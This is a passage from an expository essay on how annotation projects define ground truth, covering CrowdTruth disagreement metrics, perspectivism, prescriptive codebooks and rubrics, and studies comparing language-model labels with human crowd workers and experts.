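The other measure is a worker's average agreement with each other worker, which is meant to reveal like-minded people. A worker counts as low quality only if they regularly disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other worker. Aroyo and Welty report that these measures are more than 90% effective in identifying low-quality workers.

Later work made the rule less protective of minorities. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, mark a worker as a spammer if the worker's two agreement scores fall outside the standard deviation for the task. They say they want to catch outliers, not punish disagreement with the majority. But suppose fifteen people label the same items, and three of them share a reading that always differs from that of the other twelve. Each of the three agrees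 with two of the fourteen others, an average of 0.14, while each of the twelve averages 0.79. The mean is 0.66 and the standard deviation 0.26, so the cut-off is 0.40 and all three fall below it. They also fail the comparison with the rest of the crowd, at 0.16 against a cut-off of 0.48. The three agree perfectly with one another, but their scores are low because the average includes the twelve workers they disagree with.

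Real minorities seldom differ on every item, and the researchers checked a sample of the excluded workers by hand. They also used a safeguard that does not depend on agreement, requiring workers who chose "none", the quickest answer, to write an explanation. This removed the incentive to choose it out of laziness.

*CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) revised the measures to keep careless work and ambiguous items from being mistaken for each other. It gives a quality score to each item, worker and label. All scores start at 1, and the program recalculates them, each weighted by the others, until they stop changing. An item's quality is the average similarity between its workers' answers. With equal weights and one label per person, this is the share of worker pairs whose labels match, which is 0.4 for the parachute item's original five votes. A worker's quality is their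 agreement with other individual workers multiplied by their agreement with the rest of the crowd, and clear items count for more in both.

The revision also replaced the cosine. The score of label $a$ on item $u$ is now the share of workers who chose it, weighted by their quality:

$$\text{score}(u,a) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(u,a)\,Q_i}{\sum_i Q_i}$$

Here $w_i(u,a)$ is 1 if worker $i$ chose the label and 0 otherwise, and $Q_i$ is the worker's quality. When each worker gives one label, the scores add up to 1 and form a label distribution.

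The procedure resembles Dawid and Skene's but treats a split vote differently. When 25 equally reliable people divide 15 to 10, the new CrowdTruth score for the majority label is 0.60, whereas Dawid and Skene's model assigned it a probability close to 1. The new score preserves most of the disagreement, although it still gives less weight to a group that is often in the minority.

### Tests against majority vote and experts

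*Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2017) tested whether crowd labels can train a working system. Fifteen workers labelled each of 3,984 sentences from medical abstracts. Medical students who had just taken the US licensing exam served as the experts and labelled 975 of the sentences, one student per sentence. The researchers also had labels from distant supervision, an automatic method that assumes a sentence expresses a relation if it contains two terms that a medical database lists as related.

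The system needed a yes or no for each relation, but it also accepted weights. The researchers counted any score of at least 0.5 as a yes. One sentence scored 0.84 for "diagnoses", so it became a positive example of that relation with a weight of 0.84. It scored 0.36 for "treats", so it became a negative example of that relation with a weight of 0.64. Disagreement therefore lowered an example's weight, which represented confidence in the example.

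The table shows how well the system did after training on each set of labels for the 975 sentences. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that it finds. A perfect system scores 1.

| Training labels | F1 for "causes" | F1 for "treats" |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, weighted by score | 0.642 | 0.854 |
| Medical students | 0.638 | 0.832 |
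| Distant supervision | 0.575 | 0.856 |
| One random crowd worker | 0.483 | 0.811 |

The crowd's labels were about as good for training as the students' and cost $0.66 a sentence instead of $2.00. With all 3,984 sentences, the crowd also scored higher than distant supervision on both relations, with 0.640 against 0.619 for "causes" and 0.880 against 0.736 for "treats".

These results support using crowds more strongly than they support crowd truth. Dumitrache and colleagues did not train a system on the majority vote of the same 15 workers, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of keeping disagreement from the benefit of having 15 votes. They also removed 47 cases from the test because their own team could not agree on an answer, which they concede puts a method designed for such cases at a disadvantage.

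To see whether ambiguity affected the system, the researchers scored it again, giving clear sentences more weight. On "causes", the F1 of the crowd-trained system rose from 0.642 to 0.687. Many of its errors were therefore on sentences that people had also found unclear.

In the later study, Dumitrache and colleagues made the comparison with majority vote on four tasks. Workers picked medical relations, matched tweets to news events, highlighted the words in a news sentence that describe an event, or described a sound in their own keywords. The table gives the F1 of the labels themselves, with no system trained on them.

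| Task | Items | Workers per item | CrowdTruth | Majority vote | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations | 975 | 15 | 0.908 | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| Events in tweets | 3,019 | 7 | 0.955 | 0.932 | no experts |
| Event words in news | 200 | 15 | 0.956 | 0.544 | 0.963 |
| Keywords for sounds | 284 | 10 | 0.843 | 0.45 or less | 0.45 or less |

CrowdTruth beat majority vote on every task. It did about as well as the experts on medical relations and news, and much better than the people who had recorded the sounds and supplied their own keywords.

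Much of CrowdTruth's advantage over majority vote probably comes from a lower threshold for accepting a label. To turn the scores into yes-or-no labels, the researchers tried a range of thresholds and reported the best one for each task, chosen on the same data they used for scoring. For medical relations, the best threshold was a cosine of 0.6. A label reaches that with 43% of the votes on a two-way split, where majority vote requires 50%, and with four votes out of twelve on a split like that of sentence 736. For news, the best threshold was 0.05, which accepts nearly every word that anyone highlighted. CrowdTruth and majority vote had almost the same precision on that task, 0.984 and 0.985, but recall was 0.929 for CrowdTruth and 0.375 for majority vote. A plain vote count with an equally low threshold might have done as well, but the study did not include one.

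The results for sounds depend heavily on the standard of comparison. When one worker heard a balloon popping and another heard a gunshot, the researchers accepted both. They ultimately accepted every keyword from workers who had passed the spam filter, so none of these keywords could count as a mistake and a more lenient rule could only score higher. This is a reasonable way to judge descriptions of a sound, but it means majority vote could not win the comparison.

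For the other tasks with experts, Dumitrache and colleagues accepted a label as correct when crowd and expert agreed, and one author decided the rest. When they scored the medical task against the experts' labels alone, majority vote did essentially as well as CrowdTruth, so CrowdTruth's advantage on that task depends on that author's decisions. CrowdTruth stayed ahead on the two open-ended tasks. The researchers reply that the expert labels contain errors, and some of their examples are convincing. For instance, the news experts had not marked "invasion" as an event in a sentence about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

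Outside researchers found smaller gains. McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, describe the score in CrowdTruth 2.0 as in effect a weighted majority vote. They varied the number of workers, their expertise, the number of labels to choose from and the number of items. Both CrowdTruth and the Dawid-Skene method beat majority vote only under certain conditions, and in many cases made no major difference. However, their comparison measures how well a method recovers a single true label, which is not the goal of crowd truth. The evidence supports the scores as a description of how people read an item, but is much weaker for the claim that they produce better single labels than a well-chosen voting rule.

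### Human label variation and perspectivism

Later researchers kept the idea that disagreement is informative but mostly dropped the cosine-based metrics. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) named their approach data perspectivism and described a weak and a strong version. Weak perspectivism collects many labels per item and then reduces them to one, while strong perspectivism keeps all the labels through training or testing. Even a weighted majority vote qualifies as weak perspectivism, so someone who believes each item has one true label could easily accept the weak version.

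Basile and colleagues also place tasks on a spectrum from objective to subjective, rather than sorting them into two kinds. No judgement is wholly subjective, because people share a language and a culture, or wholly objective, because even a sensor works under particular conditions. They place some medical tasks nearer the subjective end than one might expect, citing a kappa of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting poor blood supply from recordings of brain activity. But low agreement is weak evidence that a task is subjective. Whether a patient's brain has enough blood is a matter of fact, and specialists may disagree about it because the recordings are hard to read.

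In the same year, *Learning from Disagreement*, by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, surveyed the evidence that annotators disagree even on tasks that look objective, such as marking parts of speech. It also surveyed methods for training systems without a single gold label. The field still lacked a common vocabulary, and similar findings appeared under names such as "hard cases", "human uncertainty" and "contested labels".

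Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed "human label variation" as an umbrella term for differences between annotators' labels. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. Plank accepts a single truth for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but not for questions such as whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no when someone has asked if everything is OK. Plank asks projects to publish every annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data, and points out that most papers with new methods for learning from variation still evaluated those methods against a single gold label.

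The case for keeping disagreement has since become partly a moral one. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, describe how researchers treated variation first as noise, then as a signal that improves performance, and finally as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They apply this last view to preference data, in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers and developers train a model to produce what people prefer. Annotators weigh accuracy, brevity and tone differently, and choosing a single winner erases those differences. For systems that must reach one decision, they suggest following courts, which issue a binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions beside it.

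If variation is valuable in itself, no accuracy result can count against keeping it. This position is sound for preferences, because the majority's preference is not the minority's. It is much less persuasive for the typhus sentences, where the labels are meant to extract medical facts and a project can fairly ask whether keeping the disagreement helps.

Munir and colleagues call the single ground truth a "positivistic fallacy" because it presents the result of many human choices as a fact about the world. They regard using a single ground truth as a decision about whose judgement counts. They review research finding that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and that men's ratings of how safe a street looks don't reflect risks that women experience. The majority label on such items depends on who is in the annotator pool. Munir and colleagues want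 projects to map the range of human experience instead of searching for one right answer.

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works and describe a shift from models that estimate one hidden truth to models that predict each annotator's answers. They distinguish systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. Gender, race and political views help to explain labels on toxic language, but demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement on tasks such as inference between sentences, so treating an annotator as representative of a demographic group can misrepresent both the person and the group.

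Dissenters, whose views perspectivist models are especially meant to preserve, are also the hardest annotators for those models to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of perspectivist model on the largest collection so far of datasets in which annotators rate texts on an ordered scale. The models generally did better on annotators who tended to agree with others. Annotators who had supplied more labels were not significantly easier to predict, so collecting more labels from each dissenter may not solve the problem.

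### Whether truth has to be relative

Aroyo and Welty present their theory of truth as the basis of the method, but some of their arguments conflict with it. They object to the rule about geographic relations because it makes annotators say that Lewinsky is in the capital when the sentence suggests that she has left. If truth were a matter of consensus, the label would be true as long as all the annotators followed the rule. A relativist could reply that only agreement among people who judge freely counts, but that reply uses something other than agreement to decide which consensus to trust.

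The experiments have the same difficulty. To show that CrowdTruth labels were better than majority labels, Dumitrache and colleagues needed a standard of correctness outside the crowd. When crowd and experts differed, that standard was a single researcher's judgement rather than a consensus.

A consensus theory is most plausible for the meaning of words, since meaning depends on how people use them. If nearly all competent speakers deny that a sentence expresses "treats", it probably doesn't. But agreement about what a word means doesn't determine the facts about the things it describes. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction, and one of their examples shows the limits of that claim. A well-known dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. They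 could have chosen otherwise, and every system trained on the data inherits their choice, but that choice had no effect on whether a particular mushroom is poisonous.

Högberg and colleagues conclude that a ground truth is reliable only in a given context, which is a more careful claim than relativism. They describe a system that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy, and into five broader classes with 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the classification is for, though the ground itself is the same under both. A team choosing a landing site, for example, may need distinctions that the five classes leave out.

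In the 2015 essay, the gadolinium sentence shows that a list of relations can include a distinction that people don't make in ordinary writing. The typhus sentence shows that readers differ in how much they infer, and the bin Laden sentence shows that a label for someone's reputation needs a date. More than one label is defensible in each case, which is enough to justify keeping the votes. The 2013 paper made the same claim, and Plank and Basile and colleagues take similar positions.

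Every part of the method works under the weaker claim. An item with one correct reading should have a clarity score near 1, and an item with several should have a lower one. The weaker claim also fits the spam filter better, because it allows some answers to be plainly wrong.

The method makes a project's job harder because it requires telling legitimate disagreement from error, which neither vote counts nor kappa can do. A vague sentence, a poor list of relations or hurried workers could all produce the same vote vector for sentence 736. The problem exists even within one person. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Basile and colleagues listed separating subjectivity from error as an open problem in 2021, and Xu and colleagues still described it as a practical challenge four years later.

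## The view that the instructions decide whether a true label exists

On this view, a label measures a concept that someone has defined, and an item has a correct label to the extent that the definition determines one. Nobody can call a label an error without knowing what the project asked its annotators to do. Two people who disagree about the parachute sentence may both be right if the codebook leaves open how much a reader may infer, but one of them is wrong if it has a rule on that point.

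The idea is familiar from social science measurement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, borrow a distinction from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. A researcher starts with a background concept, the loose set of meanings people attach to a word such as "democracy", and then chooses a systematized concept, the specific formulation for one study. Annotators can be right or wrong about the study's formulation. In a codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan, which Nakamura and colleagues reprint, an attack whose main target is a police checkpoint does not count as terrorism, even if it harms civilians. If every annotator labelled such an attack "terrorism", they would all be wrong.

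### Asking for a ruling or for an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to instruct annotators. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the one belief set out in the codebook and put their own aside. In descriptive annotation, they give their own judgement. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

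The choice changes what a split vote means. In a prescriptive project, it means that an annotator misapplied the codebook or the codebook was inadequate, and the team can correct the label or rewrite the rule. Agreement is then a useful but noisy measure of quality. In a descriptive project, a split may reflect a real difference in belief, and kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is. Röttger and colleagues concede that descriptive labels also contain careless errors, which are hard to find when no answer counts as correct.

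They are most critical of projects that never choose. They reviewed eleven datasets of abusive language and could not place two of them in either camp. For one of the two, annotators received eleven detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which they had to judge for themselves. Labels like these don't consistently apply one standard, and they are also a poor survey of opinion because the annotators were trying to follow criteria.

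Röttger and colleagues then tested how much the instructions matter. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives the average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators and corrects for chance.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
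|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as prescriptive | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The 73.9% agreement is less impressive than it looks, since the two figures for that group imply that chance alone would produce about 67%. But the researchers chose only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so people would probably agree more on ordinary posts.

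The control group is the most informative. Its members answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech (abuse aimed at a protected group, or at someone for belonging to one), and they agreed with each other no more than people who reported their feelings did. The same posts also tended to divide both groups. A short definition therefore did little by itself to raise agreement. The prescriptive group's prompt also asked for objective judgements, so the detailed guidelines may not explain all of that group's higher agreement. The experiment still counts against Aroyo and Welty's claim that crowd workers won't read long instructions. The prescriptive group had to click a link to see the criteria, and evidently enough of them did so to raise agreement.

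However, the experiment measured only agreement. Röttger and colleagues do not report how often the labels matched what the writers of the guidelines intended.

Someone also has to choose which belief a prescriptive codebook encodes, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that minority beliefs may be lost if marginalised people have no part in writing it. They argue that people can examine a written standard and object to it. This is an advantage over a majority vote among annotators who each applied a private standard, because the vote also favours one belief but leaves no record of what it was.

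### Judging facts and judging violations

Even when a codebook defines its terms, the labels can depend on which question annotators answer. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and a set of rules for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or short texts.

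One group of workers, who did not see the code, said whether each of the three features was present in each item. If a worker reported any of them, the researchers recorded a violation. Another group read the code, said whether each item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled every item.

Workers who judged violations directly found fewer of them than the fact-finding group's answers implied. The two procedures ought to give the same result, because if large dogs are forbidden and a dog is large, it breaks the rule. The share of workers finding a violation differed on average by under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals that divided the fact-finding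 group, it was significant for 63%.

Arithmetic may explain some of the gap. If a worker has a 10% chance of saying yes to each of three doubtful features, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one yes is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. It probably doesn't explain all of the gap, because people who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, although they reported the features as reasons for a verdict.

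Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. They told a third group the purpose of the factual labels, for example that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school, but that group's labels still differed from the direct judgements. Neither asking about compliance instead of violation nor changing the order of the questions made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. Wrongly finding that a dog violates a rule could lead to its owner losing their home, a more serious result than a wrong description of the dog as large.

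The gap also appeared in trained models. Models trained on the factual labels predicted direct judgements of violation less accurately and wrongly reported violations more often. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from adding 20–40% label noise to the training data or removing 50–95% of the data.

The direct judgements count as correct in these figures, which favours models trained on the same kind of label. Balagopalan and colleagues justify this by saying that the systems are supposed to reproduce human judgement. But a landlord who wanted the pet policy applied literally could use the factual labels as the standard and conclude that the other workers were too lenient. "Has a prohibited feature" and "deserves to be found in violation" are different concepts, and each can have correct labels, so the question annotators are asked is part of a label's definition in a codebook.

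Balagopalan and colleagues argue that even Röttger's prescriptive group was describing facts, because nobody asked them whether a post violated a policy. But deciding whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is close to ruling on a violation, even if the annotator is never told about a penalty.

### Whether clearer rules improve the labels

Aroyo and Welty's third myth is that detailed guidelines help. They argued that such guidelines raise agreement without raising quality. Nakamura and colleagues provide some evidence on both points, using a task from an earlier study by Schub. Annotators read what US officials told their leaders during Cold War crises and decide whether each text is mainly about an adversary's politics and will to fight, or about military matters.

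The three researchers, all doctoral students with training in political science, labelled 100 texts with a basic codebook and later relabelled them with a revised one. Agreement among them, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement with the researchers also rose for most of the recent language models tested, but it fell for two weak ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models may be less able to apply a more complex codebook consistently.

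They describe the revision as having clearer definitions and more explicit rules, but the two codebooks as printed have almost the same definitions and rules. The main addition is four worked examples, including a military one about attacks on enemy base camps in Cambodia and a political one about Iranians' rage against the Shah. The revised version still includes the remark that texts mixing the two subjects may be hard to code. The examples may have raised agreement more than the definitions did, but the experiment did not test them separately.

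The coders had already seen the texts, and one of them had written the revision, so familiarity may account for part of the improvement. In a smaller test that avoids this problem, Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned 10 crowd workers to the old codebook and 12 to the new one, and everyone labelled the same 20 texts. Alpha among the workers was 0.05 with the old codebook and 0.36 with the new one. Workers using the new codebook also agreed with the three researchers more often (66% against 60%), but that difference could be due to chance.

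The coders could have agreed more often because they had settled on a concept of their own, so the researchers compared their coding with the labels from Schub's study. Under the revised codebook, the coders disagreed with those labels about as often as with one another, and much less often than before. The new instructions therefore seem to have kept them close to the original concept. This is evidence against the third myth, but it comes from a single task, and the added examples came from Schub's own article.

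Aroyo and Welty's objection still applies to some rules. Nakamura and colleagues themselves warn that a rule to code every unclear text as "no" may increase agreement but reduce validity.

### When a rule settles a question and when it forces a choice

The Pakistan codebook contains both kinds of rule. Researchers are free to decide that an attack on a checkpoint belongs with attacks on government forces. Others might prefer a broader definition of terrorism, but the rule defines the category, and a news report usually contains the facts annotators need to apply it.

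Another entry describes a report that unidentified assailants injured a woman and her son. The codebook gives it as an example of terrorism, not assassination, because the attack does not appear to target those two people in particular. But the codebook also defines terrorism as premeditated and politically motivated violence, and the report mentions no motive. Annotators who follow the example will all agree on a claim that the text doesn't support. The rule that places Monica Lewinsky in the capital has the same problem.

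A rule can settle where a category ends, but it can't supply information that is missing from the item. For the Pakistani report, a better codebook would have a label for attacks with no stated motive. It would be clear whether that label was correct, because anyone can check whether the report includes a motive.

The right rule for labeling the parachute sentence depends on the dataset's purpose. If the dataset is meant to capture strict logical inference, the instructions could tell annotators to accept only what the context guarantees, and "neutral" would then be correct. The same rule would be wrong for a dataset meant to record what ordinary readers infer. SNLI's split votes on this sentence therefore partly reflect instructions that left the purpose open.

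Sometimes graders disagree only because the instructions lack a rule. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes the marking of essays for the Thai bar exam. The regulation gives a correct answer 0 or 1 point if its reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is good, but it does not cover a correct answer that omits the decisive legal citation. Three examiners gave one such answer 1, 7 and 8 points, and three language models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All six judged the answer correct, and each model's explanation named the provision that the answer had omitted.

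The examiners' average is 5.3, a mark that none of them thought right. More examiners would give a more stable average, but they would not reveal a true mark, because the regulation does not determine one. An extra sentence saying how much a citation should count would determine one, but whoever wrote it would be deciding that weight rather than discovering it.

### Paying experts to write the rules

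AI companies now buy prescriptive labelling on a large scale as grading rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging answers to a question. A computer can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement the way it can test whether a program runs. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who train AI systems, companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write strict criteria for good work. One of these professionals, a former journalist, joined a project in which people wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made the answers ideal. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, the start-up that hired her, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day.

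In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), the gold label comes from an expert applying written criteria, not from a vote among annotators. Each criterion is a single statement about the ideal answer, weighted from 1 for trivial points to 5 for critical ones, and a second clinician reviews the list. An expert then marks each criterion as met or unmet, and three language models do the same. If at least two of the models disagree with the expert, the expert looks again, and that second rating is final.

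Breaking a judgement into small yes-or-no questions can greatly improve consistency. In *RubricsTree* (2026), on health assistants, an automatic grader that used such questions agreed with a panel of experts at a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for a grader that worked from general principles. Some disagreement remains even when everyone uses the same criteria. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), which covered 12 selected cancer cases, experts and an automatic judge gave exactly the same rating 80.1% of the time.

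Rubrics also move part of the disagreement to an earlier stage, when experts choose the criteria. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts voted to keep or delete each proposed criterion. The team used their comments to revise the wording, but a criterion needed only two votes to stay, so it could enter the rubric over one expert's objection. Graders who later applied that criterion might agree completely, and their agreement would not show that an expert had objected to it.

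Experts can instead write their uncertainty into the rule. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), clinicians matched the wording of each criterion to the strength of the evidence, distinguishing a finding "suggestive of" a disease from one "diagnostic of" it. A grader can then give a definite answer about whether a response expressed the right degree of doubt.

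A precise rubric may still measure the wrong thing. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored six student essays and 24 essays by language models on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays received higher totals overall, but the paper attributes this to what the rubric rewards rather than to better writing in every respect. A teacher could reasonably prefer one of the students' essays even if all the scores were correct under the rubric.

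## The case for letting language models label instead of people

If a codebook determines which label is correct, it should not matter who applies it. A large language model can read the same instructions as a person, and it works faster, costs less and doesn't get tired. The case also depends on the claim that recent models agree with careful annotators about as often as those annotators agree with one another. If they do, a project that would accept labels from any one careful person has little reason to refuse a model's.

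### The first comparisons

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave ChatGPT and crowd workers on Mechanical Turk the same codebooks. The 6,183 texts were tweets and news articles, most about content moderation, the screening of what users post online. Tasks included deciding whether a tweet was relevant to the subject and which of fourteen policy frames it used. Political science students trained for the job supplied the gold labels. The researchers scored accuracy only on texts where two students had agreed, which left out many of the hardest ones.

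ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd price. The saving depends on what workers are paid, however. In Snow and colleagues' 2008 experiment, crowd labels cost about $0.001 each, less than ChatGPT's did fifteen years later.

ChatGPT was also more consistent. Two runs of the model matched on 91% of texts at its default setting and on 97% at a less random one, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. But running one model twice is more like having one person label a text twice than having two people label it, and a model that misapplies a rule will probably do so both times. Its accuracy was also uneven. It correctly labelled only 59% of tweets from January 2023 as being about content moderation or not, partly because it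 misclassified tweets about the suspension of particular users.

Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, used US senators' public party membership as the standard instead of human labels. The model and human annotators read 500 tweets that senators had posted before the 2020 election and guessed whether each came from a Democrat or a Republican. The test could therefore show that the model was right where people were wrong. The journal version, Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, replaced the original two researchers with three experts with doctorates and also tested the model on tweets from ten more countries. The table gives the US results.

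| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Majority of three experts | 86.0% |
| Most common answer of ten crowd workers | 85.4% |
| Average expert | 83.0% |
| BERT, a smaller model trained on 10,000 labelled tweets | 80.8% |
| Average crowd worker | 80.4% |

Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written a tweet praising Down Syndrome Awareness Month. GPT-4 correctly chose Republican and, when Törnberg asked for a reason, linked the tweet to the party's opposition to abortion. Törnberg warns that such an explanation may be a rationalisation. He also expects that the experts did better in this study than they would in a real project, because 500 tweets are too few to tire them.

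A senator's party is a fact about the tweet's author that a well-informed guesser can often work out, so the result is weaker evidence that a model can apply a researcher's own definition of a concept such as terrorism. GPT-4 may also have been trained on some of the 2020 tweets, a risk that Gilardi and colleagues reduced in their own study by adding new tweets from 2023.

Other early results were less favourable. In *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's performance varied by task and that conventional classifiers trained on labelled examples did better.

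Models have improved a lot since then, and several 2026 studies find that they agree with people as well as people agree with one another. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of standard and optional car features, kappa was 0.682 between a model and a person and 0.641 between two people. Only 108 of the 1,301 tasks had labels from two people, and the paper claims only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), where the task was to record what research papers report about their annotators, the best of six models matched people 79.9% of the time, and people matched one another 79.2%.

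The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people agreed with one another more than with the models when marking the exact words where a translation went wrong. It also cites a comparison of 11 models on 20 tasks, in which the models' labels were closer to non-experts' labels than to experts'.

### Fourteen political science studies

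The broadest evidence for replacing human annotators comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who repeated one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies. They drew 100 texts at random from each study. Thirteen language models, from Mistral-7B (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the texts. The three researchers, all doctoral students, used the same codebooks to label the same texts, without discussing the texts with each other.

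Agreement among the three depended heavily on the task. Alpha was 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning and −0.02 for spotting emotive rhetoric in parliament, where two coders matched on only 53% of texts. Nakamura and colleagues therefore split the studies into two groups of seven, by whether alpha among the coders was above or below 0.4.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
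| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and people, without Mistral-7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when people are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when people are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

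The last two rows use Gini impurity. If a share $p$ of the models label a text "yes", its impurity is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. Among thirteen models, a 12–1 split scores 0.14 and an 11–2 split scores 0.26.

The models disagreed about three times as much on the texts that divided people as on the others, which suggests that their errors are related to what people find difficult. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or coding rules. They found that revising one of the codebooks raised agreement among people and among most models.

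On the less reliable tasks, the models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. A model can do this without special insight by giving the most popular answer. On the headphones item from SNLI, an annotator who did so would match 93 of the 100 readers, while two readers picked at random match only 87% of the time. Someone who believes in one true label could say that such an annotator makes fewer mistakes, and a defender of crowd truth could say that it leaves out the minority reading, and agreement scores are consistent with both views.

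Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States and gave each one 20 texts from a single study. Half were the texts the models agreed on most, and half were the texts they agreed on least. On these texts, average alpha with the three coders was 0.20 for the crowd and 0.33 for the models, and the models came closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 studies. The crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Once the analysis adjusted for differences between tasks, the workers' education, political knowledge and time spent did not reliably predict their agreement with the coders.

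The researchers see "little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coding" on quality alone. Their procedure still relies on people, who write the codebook, test it on a small random sample and exclude any model that agrees with them much less than they agree with each other. Several models then label further texts, and people review the ones on which the models disagree. Paid human time therefore goes to the texts most likely to expose a gap in the codebook.

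### Whether the three coders were a fair benchmark

The three coders were the paper's authors, who were trained in political science but not in these tasks. They skipped the pilots and discussions that coding teams normally use. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, so the models had a lower standard to match. The scores are also fragile because each study had only 100 texts. In four studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes", so changing a single label could move alpha considerably.

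The researchers used GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, to help write the codebooks from descriptions in the published articles. Instructions that a model helped to write may suit models better than people, which is another reason for caution.

An additional test by Nakamura and colleagues addresses part of this criticism. It used three other projects with detailed codebooks written by the original researchers, and two of these projects had more than two categories. In a three-category coding of political texts, the original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 with one another, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had an alpha of about 0.44 with them. On the Pakistani political violence reports, which have 12 categories, the same two models scored 0.64 and 0.67 against the original labels, while the three doctoral students scored 0.46. Weaker models did not consistently do as well.

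The researchers also asked five specialists to label texts from two of the 14 studies, on climate security and fiscal policy. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed, so expertise did not settle the contested texts. On those texts, the specialists matched the crowd workers 66% of the time and the models 56% of the time. With only 20 contested texts, this difference could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that models resemble experts on the hardest cases.

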